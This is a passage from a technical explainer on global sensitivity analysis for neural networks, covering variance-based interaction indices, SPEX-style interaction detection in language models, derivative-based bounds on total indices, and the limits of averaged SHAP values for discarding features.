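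Larger networks appear to have stronger interactions. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) estimated the mean dimension of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small network, 5.55 for the much deeper DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. Among ResNets, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, then levelled off at around 8. It also rose during training before settling. These values are small for a function of 3,072 inputs, but they are all above 2, so they don't guarantee that single inputs explain any of the variance.

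The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Hahn and colleagues used the negative log probability of the correct class as the output. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, they described each photograph by its principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns spread across the whole image. Interactions between these patterns differ from interactions between pixels. The estimates are also approximate, because uncorrelated patterns can still depend on one another.

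The weighted sums inside a network add no interactions, so interactions arise in the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. Hahn and colleagues found that an untrained network with random weights and 200 inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with the smoother hyperbolic tangent. They also trained a network to imitate an engineering model that uses 12 uncertain inputs to predict the radiation dose from buried nuclear waste. The trained network's mean dimension was about 2. The total index was 0.66 for the stream flow rate and 0.63 for the speed of groundwater in the upper rock layer. These add up to more than 1, which is possible only if inputs interact.

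Later work has either changed the input distribution or defined interactions differently. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) measures mean dimension on random binary inputs, because the true distribution behind a training set is usually unknown. This is easy to compute and indicates how sensitive a network is, but it describes the response to inputs that users may never supply. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures how the joint effect of a pair of inputs depends on the number of other inputs left visible, which it calls the order. Across many types of network, pairs interacted strongly when very few or nearly all of the other inputs were visible, and less strongly in between. This is compatible with a low mean dimension, because a high-order interaction here is between two inputs in a nearly complete image, not among a large group of inputs.

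### Indices over masks of one image

Some variance-based indices are local, though they are easy to mistake for global ones. Fel and colleagues designed a method that uses such indices to explain a network's output for one image. They divide the image into regions and draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each. A region keeps its original pixels at 1 and fades to a baseline colour, such as black, at 0. They run the network on many of these masked copies and calculate each region's first-order and total indices. Comparing the two shows which regions act jointly. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was also visible.

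Written out, the total index for region i of an image x is:

Tᵢ(x) = E_M[Var(f(Φ(x, M)) | M₋ᵢ)] / Var_M(f(Φ(x, M)))

M is the random mask and Φ(x, M) is the masked image. Only M varies, while x stays fixed, so the index is global over masks but local to one image. Fel and colleagues present it as an explanation of a single prediction, but readers who know Sobol indices from global sensitivity analysis may mistake the heatmap for a description of the network in general.

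Averaging such indices over many images does not turn them into global ones. We can check this with f = X₁ + X₂X₃ and masks that keep each variable with probability ½ and otherwise set it to 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the total indices of X₁, X₂ and X₃ over masks are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.29. At (1, 0, 0) they are 1, 0 and 0. If we average the variances over the whole distribution of inputs before dividing, we get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.29. X₁ then seems twice as important as X₂, although their true total indices are both 0.5. Averaging over more inputs would not correct this, because masking measures the effect of removing a variable, while the global index measures the effect of giving it another value from the distribution.

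Hoyt and Owen's indices for the digit network are global in the sense that each pixel takes values from many images. Their maps make sense because every digit is centred and scaled to the same size, so a given pixel plays a similar role in each image, which is not true of ordinary photographs.

Accounting for interactions also does not guarantee a useful explanation. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods, including the one based on Sobol indices, helped real users little in complex situations, though they were enough to identify biases in simpler ones.

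### Interactions in language models

Researchers usually measure interactions in language models by masking parts of one text, so their results are local to that text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores. But the favourable meaning comes from the two words together, so masking "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress" and turns the model's prediction negative.

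SPEX describes the output as a function of which words are masked. If each word has an even chance of being masked, we can write this function as a sum with one coefficient F(S) for every group of words S:

f(mask) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of masked words in S)

This is a Fourier transform for on/off inputs. The square of each coefficient is the variance that its group contributes, so the transform gives the same variance decomposition, with masks in place of the input distribution. The best additive summary therefore explains a share of the variance over masks equal to the sum of the first-order indices. The remaining variance is due to interactions, and trying more masks doesn't reduce it.

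A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so testing every group is impractical. SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few groups have large coefficients. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal, and identifies the important groups from how the output changes. Most of the groups that Kang and colleagues found had fewer than five members.

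SPEX was tested on film reviews with a small classifier, and on two sets of questions about written passages with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For each text, the test compared the fitted explanation's predictions with the model's actual output on 10,000 new random masks. SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score inputs one by one. In one case, the answer to a question depended on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important group of three.

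The test against human judgement was weaker than this example suggests, because people had marked which sentences in the dataset were needed for an answer but not how they combine. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such a list is poorly suited to testing explanations about combinations. A method could find all the right sentences and still be wrong about whether the model needs all of them or any one of them.

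Kang and colleagues also studied a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever would only risk a muscle strain. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model incorrectly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer as a group. This combination is typical of the original problem, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overfitted to it. This is plausible, but testing it would require other altered puzzles, since the interaction was measured on a single prompt.

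Finding interactions this way takes about 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 words, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). Their method, *ProxySPEX*, needs roughly a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits a set of small decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, its explanations were on average about 15 to 25% more accurate than additive ones. As the number of masks grew, the additive fits stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, as we would expect if interactions account for the remaining variance.

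Butler and colleagues also listed the groups of inputs with the largest coefficients in 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member at a time from each group, the smaller group was also on the list in more than 80% of cases. If "never" and "fails" have a strong joint effect, for example, each word usually has a strong effect of its own. Under this pattern, an additive method will often identify the right inputs, even if it gets their effects wrong. The product X₂X₃ with zero means is an exception, because neither input has any effect alone. Such exceptions seem to be uncommon among the largest interactions in these two tasks, but 40 examples can't show that they are rare elsewhere. Butler and colleagues confirmed with artificial functions that ProxySPEX performs worse when such exceptions are common.

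A larger study suggests that many interactions do not survive small changes to the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks. They presented each question in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The inputs were the words of the question and its options, and the output was the log-odds of the correct answer. For two words a and b, the interaction is:

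I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the output when only the listed words are visible. Larger groups use the same alternating sum over all their subsets. The top 3 to 5% of interactions reproduced the models' outputs closely.

In one question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. Across all the questions, when a format change altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign and only 2.7 to 6.8% remained similar in both sign and size. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

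Qin and colleagues summarised each model's instability as the average difference between an interaction's two values, relative to their average size. Scores can range from 0 for identical values to 2 for values of opposite sign. The models scored from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the most stable model was far from consistent, since two values of the same sign would have to differ by a factor of about 4.5 to score 1.268. Scores were lower for larger models, for models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and for prompts with worked examples, mostly because interactions among few words became more stable.

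Interactions among many words were the least stable, but part of this may be due to the measure. Computing an interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If a change of format shifts each output by a small random amount, the shifts accumulate, and the interaction moves about 32 times as much as a typical output. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form for SPEX partly because interactions defined by alternating sums amplify small variations in this way. The greater stability of interactions among few words is therefore only limited evidence that models process simple combinations more reliably. Still, anyone making a general claim about a model should include different prompt formats in the input distribution, because interactions found in one format may be absent in another.

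### When an additive summary is good enough

A model's interactions can be few and still have strong effects. Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 coefficients to describe a model's response to masks of a review with 256 to 512 words, and Qin and colleagues reproduced outputs from a small fraction of interactions. These results mean that analysts can find and list the important interactions, but they don't justify ignoring them. For example, the function X₁ + X₂X₃ has only one interaction, between two inputs, and it accounts for half of the variance.

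For a ranking claim, an additive summary is safe when the gaps between inputs are larger than the interactions. If one input's first-order index is greater than another's total index, the first input ranks higher on both measures. When the means in the example are 3, X₂ has a first-order index of 0.45 and X₁ has a total index of 0.05, so X₂ matters more. If the means are 0, X₁ and X₂ tie on the total index and only the first-order index separates them, so the ranking depends on whether interactions should count. When interactions are strong but involve only pairs, analysts can report scores for pairs as well as for single inputs. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, but most are usually negligible.

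A claim that an input is irrelevant requires a small total index, no matter how small the first-order index is. If Tᵢ is 0.01, replacing Xᵢ with a random draw changes the output by about 0.14 standard deviations in root mean square. That may be enough to support a claim about typical inputs, but not the strict claim that the output never changes appreciably. The total index would be the same if the replacement changed the output by 14 standard deviations once in 10,000 cases and left it unchanged in the rest.

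## When do averaged gradients bound an input's influence?

Estimating total indices directly can take a great many model runs, whereas gradients take much less computation. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, point out that reverse-mode differentiation, also used to train neural networks, gives the slopes for all inputs at once with at most about six times the computation of one run. A single slope can mislead. For example, f = X₁ + X₂X₃ has zero slope in X₂ at the origin, even though X₂ affects the output elsewhere. But the average of an input's squared slopes over the whole input distribution sets an upper limit on its total index. This kind of pooled local explanation therefore has a mathematical guarantee, but only under conditions that many uses of neural networks don't meet.

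### From slopes to variance

Sensitivity analysts call the average squared slope a derivative-based global sensitivity measure:

Gᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

A Poincaré inequality connects it to variance. For a function g of one random variable X, the inequality is:

Var(g(X)) ≤ C × E[g′(X)²]

The constant C depends on the distribution of X but not on g. A function whose slope is small on average must therefore be close to constant. If g takes different values at two points, it must slope somewhere between them, and that slope raises the average as long as X is likely enough to land there.

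To get from one variable to many, we fix all the inputs except Xᵢ and treat the output as a function of Xᵢ alone. The inequality then limits the variance that Xᵢ causes at those values of the other inputs:

Var(f | X₋ᵢ) ≤ C × E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)² | X₋ᵢ]

If the inputs are independent, Xᵢ has the same distribution whatever the others are, so the same C applies everywhere. Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into the numerator of the total index and the right side into C × Gᵢ. Dividing by the output variance gives:

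Tᵢ ≤ C × Gᵢ / Var(f)

Ilya Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko proved this for uniform and normal inputs in 2009. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended it to a broad class of continuous distributions. The smallest valid constants for some common ones are:

| Distribution of the input | Constant C |
|---|---|
| Normal with variance σ² | σ² |
| Uniform from a to b | (b − a)²/π² |
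| Exponential with rate λ | 4/λ² |
| Symmetric triangular from a to b | about 0.043 (b − a)² |

In the example, where all three inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope for X₂ is X₃. Its average is 0, but its average square is 1. The output variance is 2 and C is 1, so the bound on the total index of X₂ is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, which equals the true value. If the means of X₂ and X₃ are 3 instead, the average square of X₃ is 10 and the output variance is 20, so the bound is still 0.5 and still equals the true value.

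The bound is exact in both cases because f is a straight line in X₂ when the other inputs are fixed, and the inequality for normal inputs becomes an equality for straight lines. For a uniform input, equality instead requires half a wave of a sine curve, steep in the middle of the range and flat at the ends. The bound for a straight line is then 12/π², or about 1.22, times the true index. Other shapes give looser bounds. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) analyse a standard test function that multiplies eight V-shaped curves, one for each input. Every bound is about 4.9 times the true index. For the most important input, the bound is 3.83, which is uninformative because the index can't exceed 1. For each of the four least important inputs, the bound is 0.0005, which is small enough to justify ignoring any one of them.

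### Signed averages and Morris's method

The statistician Max Morris published a finite-step version of this approach in 1991. His method picks many random base points, moves one input at a time by a step Δ, and records an elementary effect for each move:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

As Δ shrinks to zero, the elementary effect becomes the gradient. Morris used a large step, comparable to the input's whole range, and summarised the effects of each input by their mean and standard deviation. The mean absolute effect was a later addition. For the worked function, with means of 0, the step size makes no difference:

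| Input | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Mean absolute effect | Mean squared effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising X₂ increases the output when X₃ is positive and lowers it when X₃ is negative. These effects cancel in the signed mean but increase the standard deviation. A high standard deviation indicates that the input interacts with others or has a curved effect. The squared mean plus the squared standard deviation equals the mean square used in the bound, so reporting both of Morris's original numbers preserves the necessary information.

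The signed average still has a use, because it gives a limit from the other side. Kucherenko and Song show that for a normal input:

σ² × (E[∂f/∂xᵢ])² / Var(f) ≤ Tᵢ

Kucherenko and Iooss give a weaker version for inputs with nonzero means, but the original holds if the input is measured from its mean. When X₂ and X₃ have mean 3, the average slope for X₂ is 3, so its total index is at least 9/20 = 0.45. The same sampled gradients therefore bound it between 0.45 and 0.5. When the means are 0, the lower limit is 0, which is uninformative. A large signed average can show that an input matters, but an input with a small one may matter too.

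The mean absolute gradient avoids cancellation, but it doesn't bound the total index either. For example, suppose f = X₁ + 100sX₂, where s equals 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and X₁ and X₂ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Both inputs have a mean absolute gradient of 1, but the total index is 0.99 for X₂ and 0.01 for X₁. The mean squared gradient Gᵢ reflects this difference correctly, at 100 for X₂ and 1 for X₁. To get a bound from the mean absolute gradient, we would also need to know the steepest slope L, since Gᵢ is at most L times the mean absolute gradient.

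### Screening a river model

Engineers mainly use the bound for screening, that is, for finding inputs they can fix before a more expensive analysis. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, applied it to a model that predicts flood levels on the Vienne, a river in France. The model has 37 uncertain inputs, which describe friction, the slope of the riverbed and the flow of water. An earlier analysis of 20,000 sampled points had already found bounds close to zero for 32 of them. Roustant and colleagues computed the smallest valid constants for the other five and compared the bounds with directly estimated total indices:

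| Input | Total index | Bound, older constant | Bound, smallest constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction at profile 11 | 0.456 | same as smallest | 0.625 |
| Friction at profile 12 | 0.016 | same as smallest | 0.029 |
| Slope at profile 11 | 0.293 | 1.844 | 0.288 |
| Slope at profile 12 | 0.015 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| Flow | 0.239 | 1.504 | 0.235 |

Two of the bounds fall slightly below the index they are meant to limit, which Roustant and colleagues attribute to sampling error. The choice of constant can change whether an input is treated as inactive. With the older constant, the slope at profile 12 could account for up to 11.6% of the variance, but the new constant lowers that bound to 1.7%, so the slope can be treated as inactive under a 5% threshold.

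Analysts can also add these bounds, because the total index of a group of inputs is never more than the sum of its members' total indices. If 32 inputs each had a bound of 0.001, all the terms involving any of them would account for at most 3.2% of the variance. Varying one input at a time from a single baseline does not give such a bound.

However, a river model is a favourable case because its inputs are continuous, the analysts chose to treat them as independent, and the water level responds to them fairly smoothly.

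### Ripples, steps and tokens

Suppose f = X₁ + 0.1 sin(100X₂), where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The second term oscillates rapidly but never moves the output by more than 0.1 in either direction. It contributes 0.005 to a total variance of 1.005, so X₂ has a total index of about 0.005. But its slope ranges from −10 to 10 and its mean squared gradient is 50, so the resulting bound on the total index is also about 50, which is 10,000 times too high. X₁ has a mean squared gradient of only 1, so ranking by gradients puts X₂ far ahead of X₁, even though X₁ explains 99.5% of the variance. Mean absolute gradients give the same wrong order, with 6.4 for X₂ and 1 for X₁.

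Morris's large steps handle this case better. With a step of 0.5, the ripple can change the output by at most 0.2, so the elementary effects of X₂ are at most 0.4 in size, compared with 1 for X₁. But Kucherenko and Iooss warn that such steps can't properly capture effects much narrower than the step. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) reports a related weakness of derivative-based measures. In numerical tests with noisy or highly variable functions, they identified the influential inputs less reliably than a new measure that does not use gradients.

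A ripple makes gradients overstate an input's influence, which is the safer error when trying to show that the input is irrelevant. A steep step can make a sampled estimate miss the influence altogether. Suppose an input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, climbs to 1 by 0.501, and stays there. The slope is 1,000 on the climb and zero everywhere else, so the mean squared gradient is 1,000. The inequality still holds, but its bound of about 405 is too high to be useful. Analysts also have to estimate the mean from a sample, and the probability that 500 random points all miss the climb is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they all miss, the estimated bound is zero, even though the input completely determines the output. If one point lands on the climb, the estimated mean squared gradient jumps to 2,000. About 3,000 points are needed for a 95% chance of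 hitting the climb at least once.

Comparing outputs would reveal the step quickly. Half the time, replacing the input with a fresh random value changes the output by about 1, so ten such pairs would miss the step only about once in a thousand attempts. The guarantee applies to the true average of the squared gradients, and a sample average can be much lower. Even for a smooth test function with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that bounds estimated from fewer than 30 samples could fall below the true indices.

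A vertical jump is worse still, because computing more gradients will never reveal it. The inequality requires that adding up slopes recovers every change in f. ReLU networks meet this condition despite their kinks, but a network's final decision, such as "approve" or "refuse", does not, because it is constant almost everywhere and jumps where it changes. Analysts can therefore apply the guarantee only to the continuous score behind the decision, and a claim about the score may not hold for the decision.

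The guarantee also fails when the input distribution has gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval, rise in the gap and equal 1 on the second. Its gradient is zero at every possible input but its variance is ¼, so no finite constant can make the inequality true.

Tokens are an extreme case of this because their embeddings are isolated points. A language model's score could be almost flat near the embeddings of "not" and "now" yet differ greatly between them. Averaging gradients over a million prompts would not bound the effect of swapping one word for the other.

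Adding random noise to the embeddings fills the gaps but may not help much. In one dimension, consider an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. Each has a constant of 1 on its own, but the mixture's constant is above 30,000, because a function can rise almost entirely in the middle, where inputs seldom fall. Integrated gradients integrates the slope along the line between two embeddings, so it recovers the exact difference in output for that pair. A limit L on the slope at every point in between would also work, since a swap could then change the output by at most L times the distance between the embeddings. Both approaches need information about points that are not tokens. For most purposes, it is simpler to swap the tokens and run the model.

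### Weights and dependent inputs

Some continuous inputs have no finite constant either. These include heavy-tailed inputs, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, deal with such cases by giving the slopes different weights at different values of the input:

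Tᵢ ≤ C_w × E[w(Xᵢ) (∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(f)

The weight w must be positive throughout the interior of the input's range, and the constant C_w depends on it. Analysts can choose w to make the bound exact for a particular rising or falling curve. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, the weight that suits straight lines is w(x) = ½x(1 − x), which counts slopes near the ends of the range less. Kucherenko and Song derived this bound earlier, and it removes the 22% overestimate mentioned above. Heredia and colleagues generalise the idea to other curves and distributions. They also propose estimating the average effect of Xᵢ from data and choosing a weight to match, provided the effect only rises or only falls. This made their bounds noticeably tighter in a flood model, but it helps little with a ripple, which rises and falls many times.

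All of this assumes independent inputs, which pixels and words are not. Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, relaxes the assumption by sorting the inputs into blocks. Inputs in the same block may depend on one another in certain ways, but the blocks must be independent. For a block of jointly normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, for example, the bound becomes:

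T_block ≤ E[(∇f)ᵀ Σ (∇f)] / Var(f)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes for the inputs in the block. Heredia tested such bounds on a flood model with eight inputs in five blocks, one of which pairs the river's flow with its friction. Heredia repeated each estimate 100 times, using only 80 sampled points each time. With the Gaussian copula, a common form of dependence, the bounds were close to the reference values for both outputs, flood level and cost, except that the bound on the effect of the dyke's height on cost was too high. With the Clayton copula, the bounds were also too high for flow and friction, and a few estimates were far off.

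A small bound shows that no input in the block has much influence, but a large one doesn't show which inputs matter. The method is therefore most useful when the blocks are small. If every part of a photograph or a prompt depends on every other part, the whole input is one block, and its total index is 1 by definition, so a bound on it adds no information.

### What averaged saliency supports

Machine-learning researchers call gradient-based scores saliency, and they pool them in several ways. The type of average determines what follows about the total index:

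| What the analyst averages | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Squared gradients | An upper bound, for independent continuous inputs with a known constant |
| Signed gradients | A lower bound for independent normal inputs, but nothing if the average is near zero |
| Absolute gradients | An upper bound only if the analyst also knows a limit on the slope |
| Squares of gradient times input | No upper bound |
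| Gradients at token embeddings | No bound on the effect of swapping tokens |

*Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) scores features by their mean absolute gradient over held-out data, in networks that learn smooth curves in place of single weights, and then rescales the scores to remove the effect of units. Squaring the gradients before averaging them would take no extra computation and would give the quantity the theorem requires, although features in real data are rarely independent.

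Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input, another common practice, loses the guarantee even if the products are squared before averaging. Squaring the product weights the squared gradient by w(x) = x², which is zero at x = 0 and so breaks the rule that weights must be positive. If an input is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the output's variance is about ¼, but the average square of gradient times input is only 0.0008. A steeper rise lowers this average further.

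Squared gradients are better suited to showing that an input is irrelevant than to ranking inputs, because the theorem limits influence only from above. A high value may reflect a strong influence or only a small, rapid fluctuation in the output. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies gradient saliency to a network trained on a topology problem, similarly cautions that high sensitivity shows that the network responds locally to a feature, but not that the feature is critical to its overall accuracy. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) presents derivative-based measures alongside SHAP as ways to assess global importance. That is reasonable for nearly linear models, where Kucherenko and Iooss say the ranking will resemble the one from total indices, but they warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear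 models. According to Heredia, practitioners rarely use derivative-based measures on their own to quantify influence.

Gradients can prove that one input matters more than another if the lower bound for the first exceeds the upper bound for the second. This is the case for X₂ and X₁ in the worked function with means of 3. In the test function with eight V-shaped curves, the two most important inputs have overlapping ranges of 0.17 to 3.83 and 0.04 to 1.18, so the bounds don't establish which of the two matters more. The upper bounds do put the function's inputs in the right order, but only because all of them are too high by the same factor.

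## Does a small average SHAP value show that an input does not matter?

According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), scientists use SHAP values to explain models far more often than any other method. Many average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and treat the result as a global importance score. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does this for three models and combines the scores into one ranking. *φ-Table* (2025) uses the same score to decide which variables enter a summary table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a study of ageing that used it to select 20 of 48 variables.

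They add that scientists are usually careful about deleting the low-scoring features. But a low score does not establish that a feature matters little, even if readers will tend to assume so. SHAP can divide a strong effect among many inputs, leaving each with a low score. When inputs depend on one another, it can also give a score of zero to an input that determines the output on every real record.

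### Two ways to fill in hidden features

To compute a SHAP value, we reveal the features of an input x one at a time and record how the expected output changes. Let v(S) be the expected output after we reveal the features in a group S. The SHAP value of feature i, out of d features, is:

φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

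Interventional SHAP fills in the hidden features from their overall distribution, whatever the revealed values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Observational SHAP fills them in only from cases that match the revealed values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose we have revealed that a patient is three years old, but not their height. Interventional SHAP draws heights from the whole population, so it runs the model on three-year-olds who are 1.8 metres tall. Observational SHAP draws heights only from three-year-olds. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the observational form but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute and remains more common in practice.

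### Dividing predictions and dividing variance

In the example f = X₁ + X₂X₃, the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Revealing X₂ before X₃ adds nothing, because the product still averages zero while X₃ is unknown. Revealing X₂ after X₃ adds x₂x₃. X₂ comes before X₃ in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its SHAP value is x₂x₃/2. X₃ gets the same value, and X₁ gets x₁.

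| Input | Mean SHAP value | Mean absolute SHAP value | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The signed means are always zero for independent inputs, so they can't measure importance. By mean absolute value, X₁ seems 2.5 times as important as X₂, although their total indices are equal. Most of the gap arises because SHAP divides the effect of the interaction between X₂ and X₃ among the two inputs, while the total index counts the full effect for each.

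The more inputs an interaction involves, the smaller each input's share becomes. Suppose f multiplies ten independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. Changing any one reverses the sign of the output, so every input has a total index of 1. But the expected output stays at zero until we reveal the last coin, and each coin comes last in a tenth of the orders, so its SHAP value is only 0.1 or −0.1.

Shapley effects, which the statistician Art Owen proposed in 2014, apply the same formula to the variance of the output. They replace the expected output v(S) with the share of variance that a group of inputs explains, Var(E[f | X_S]) / Var(f). They are never negative and add up to 1. When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved, so X₂ and X₃ get a quarter each. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*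 (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) explains that, in this case, an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order index and its total index.

Borgonovo and colleagues also show that Shapley effects are averages of local scores, though not of ordinary SHAP values. To compute these scores at each input point, we square the gap between v(S) and the overall mean, then divide the result among the features. In the worked function, the score for X₂ is x₂²x₃²/2 + ⅔x₁x₂x₃. Its average is ½, a quarter of the output variance of 2. Squaring the ordinary SHAP values and averaging them gives only ¼, so the order of squaring and dividing matters when pooling local scores into a share of variance.

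A small Shapley effect does not prove irrelevance either. Each of the ten coins has a Shapley effect of only 0.1 but a total index of 1. With d independent inputs, however, the total index is at most d times the Shapley effect, so if one of ten such inputs has a Shapley effect of 0.001, its total index is at most 0.01.

*MinShap* (2026) explains why attribution and feature selection need different measures. A Shapley value averages what a feature adds to every group of other features, whereas someone deciding whether to drop the feature needs to know what it adds once all the others are available. The same problem affects SAGE, a related method that divides a model's predictive performance, rather than its output, among the features. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms alone do not make such scores suitable for choosing features.

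### Zero on every input that occurs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more serious failure of interventional SHAP. In their main example, all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The function varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

They found such functions by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It applies because SHAP values are weighted sums of the function's values. They divided the plane into a grid, required the first feature's SHAP value to be zero in every cell containing data, and maximised the difference between the function's values in two cells that differ only in that feature. A grid of nine cells, four of them with data, is enough to construct such a function.

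We can build an example of that size by hand. Let the data consist of four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let the model be:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

On these four points, f equals x₁. At (1, 0), revealing X₁ first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, because the model outputs 1 when X₂ is 0, which is half the time, and −3 when X₂ is ±1. Revealing X₂ first leaves the expected output at 0, and revealing X₁ then raises it to 1. The SHAP value of X₁ is the average of −1 and 1, which is zero. By symmetry it is also zero at (−1, 0), and at the other two points every contribution of X₁ is zero.

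The mean absolute SHAP value of X₁ is therefore exactly zero, while that of X₂ is 0.5. An analyst who kept only X₂ could not tell an output of 1 from an output of −1. The outputs of −3 and 3 at the corners, where there are no data, cancel the effect of X₁ on the real points in the SHAP calculation. Computing SHAP values for more real records would not help, because the value for X₁ is zero on all of them.

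### What shuffling the data guarantees

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing SHAP values over an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. In the four-point example, this adds points at the centre and the corners. The SHAP value of X₁ is 2 or −2 at each corner, and the corners together make up a quarter of the extended distribution, so the mean absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5.

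Their Theorem 6 states that an input's SHAP value is zero at every point the extended distribution can produce if and only if the function does not depend on that input at any of those points. The proof is short for two inputs. A zero SHAP value for X₁ means that:

f(x₁, x₂) + a(x₁) = b(x₂) + constant

Here a(x₁) is the average output when we fix X₁ and redraw X₂, and b(x₂) is the average when we fix X₂ and redraw X₁. If the equation holds for every combination of x₁ and x₂, we can fix x₁ and average both sides over X₂, which gives 2a(x₁) on the left and a constant on the right. So a(x₁) is constant, and therefore f depends only on x₂. This argument fails on the ring because the equation holds for only some values of x₂ at each x₁.

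Real SHAP values are rarely exactly zero, so Theorem 11 deals with small ones. It assumes that the output lies between 0 and 1 and that we both compute and average the SHAP values over the extended distribution. If the mean absolute value for feature i is at most ε, then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies:

E[(f − g)²] < d²ε

The variance decomposition helps to explain the factor d². With independent inputs, a SHAP value is the sum of all the terms that involve feature i, each divided by the number of inputs in its group. Its average square is therefore Σ Vᵤ/|u|², summed over the groups u that contain i. No group has more than d members, so multiplying by d² gives at least Σ Vᵤ, which is the total index times the output variance. That is also the error of the best g. And since no SHAP value here exceeds 1 in size, its average square is no larger than its average absolute value:

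Tᵢ × Var(f) ≤ d² × E[φᵢ²] ≤ d²ε

The bound is weak when there are many features. Any output between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so a constant g achieves an error of 0.25 or less. The theorem therefore adds information only if ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.0025 for ten features and 0.000025 for a hundred. Averaging the squares of the same SHAP values gives a tighter bound. If we rescale the coin example so that its outputs are 0 and 1, each SHAP value has a magnitude of 0.05. The bound from absolute values is then 100 × 0.05 = 5, while the bound from squares is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, which is the true error.

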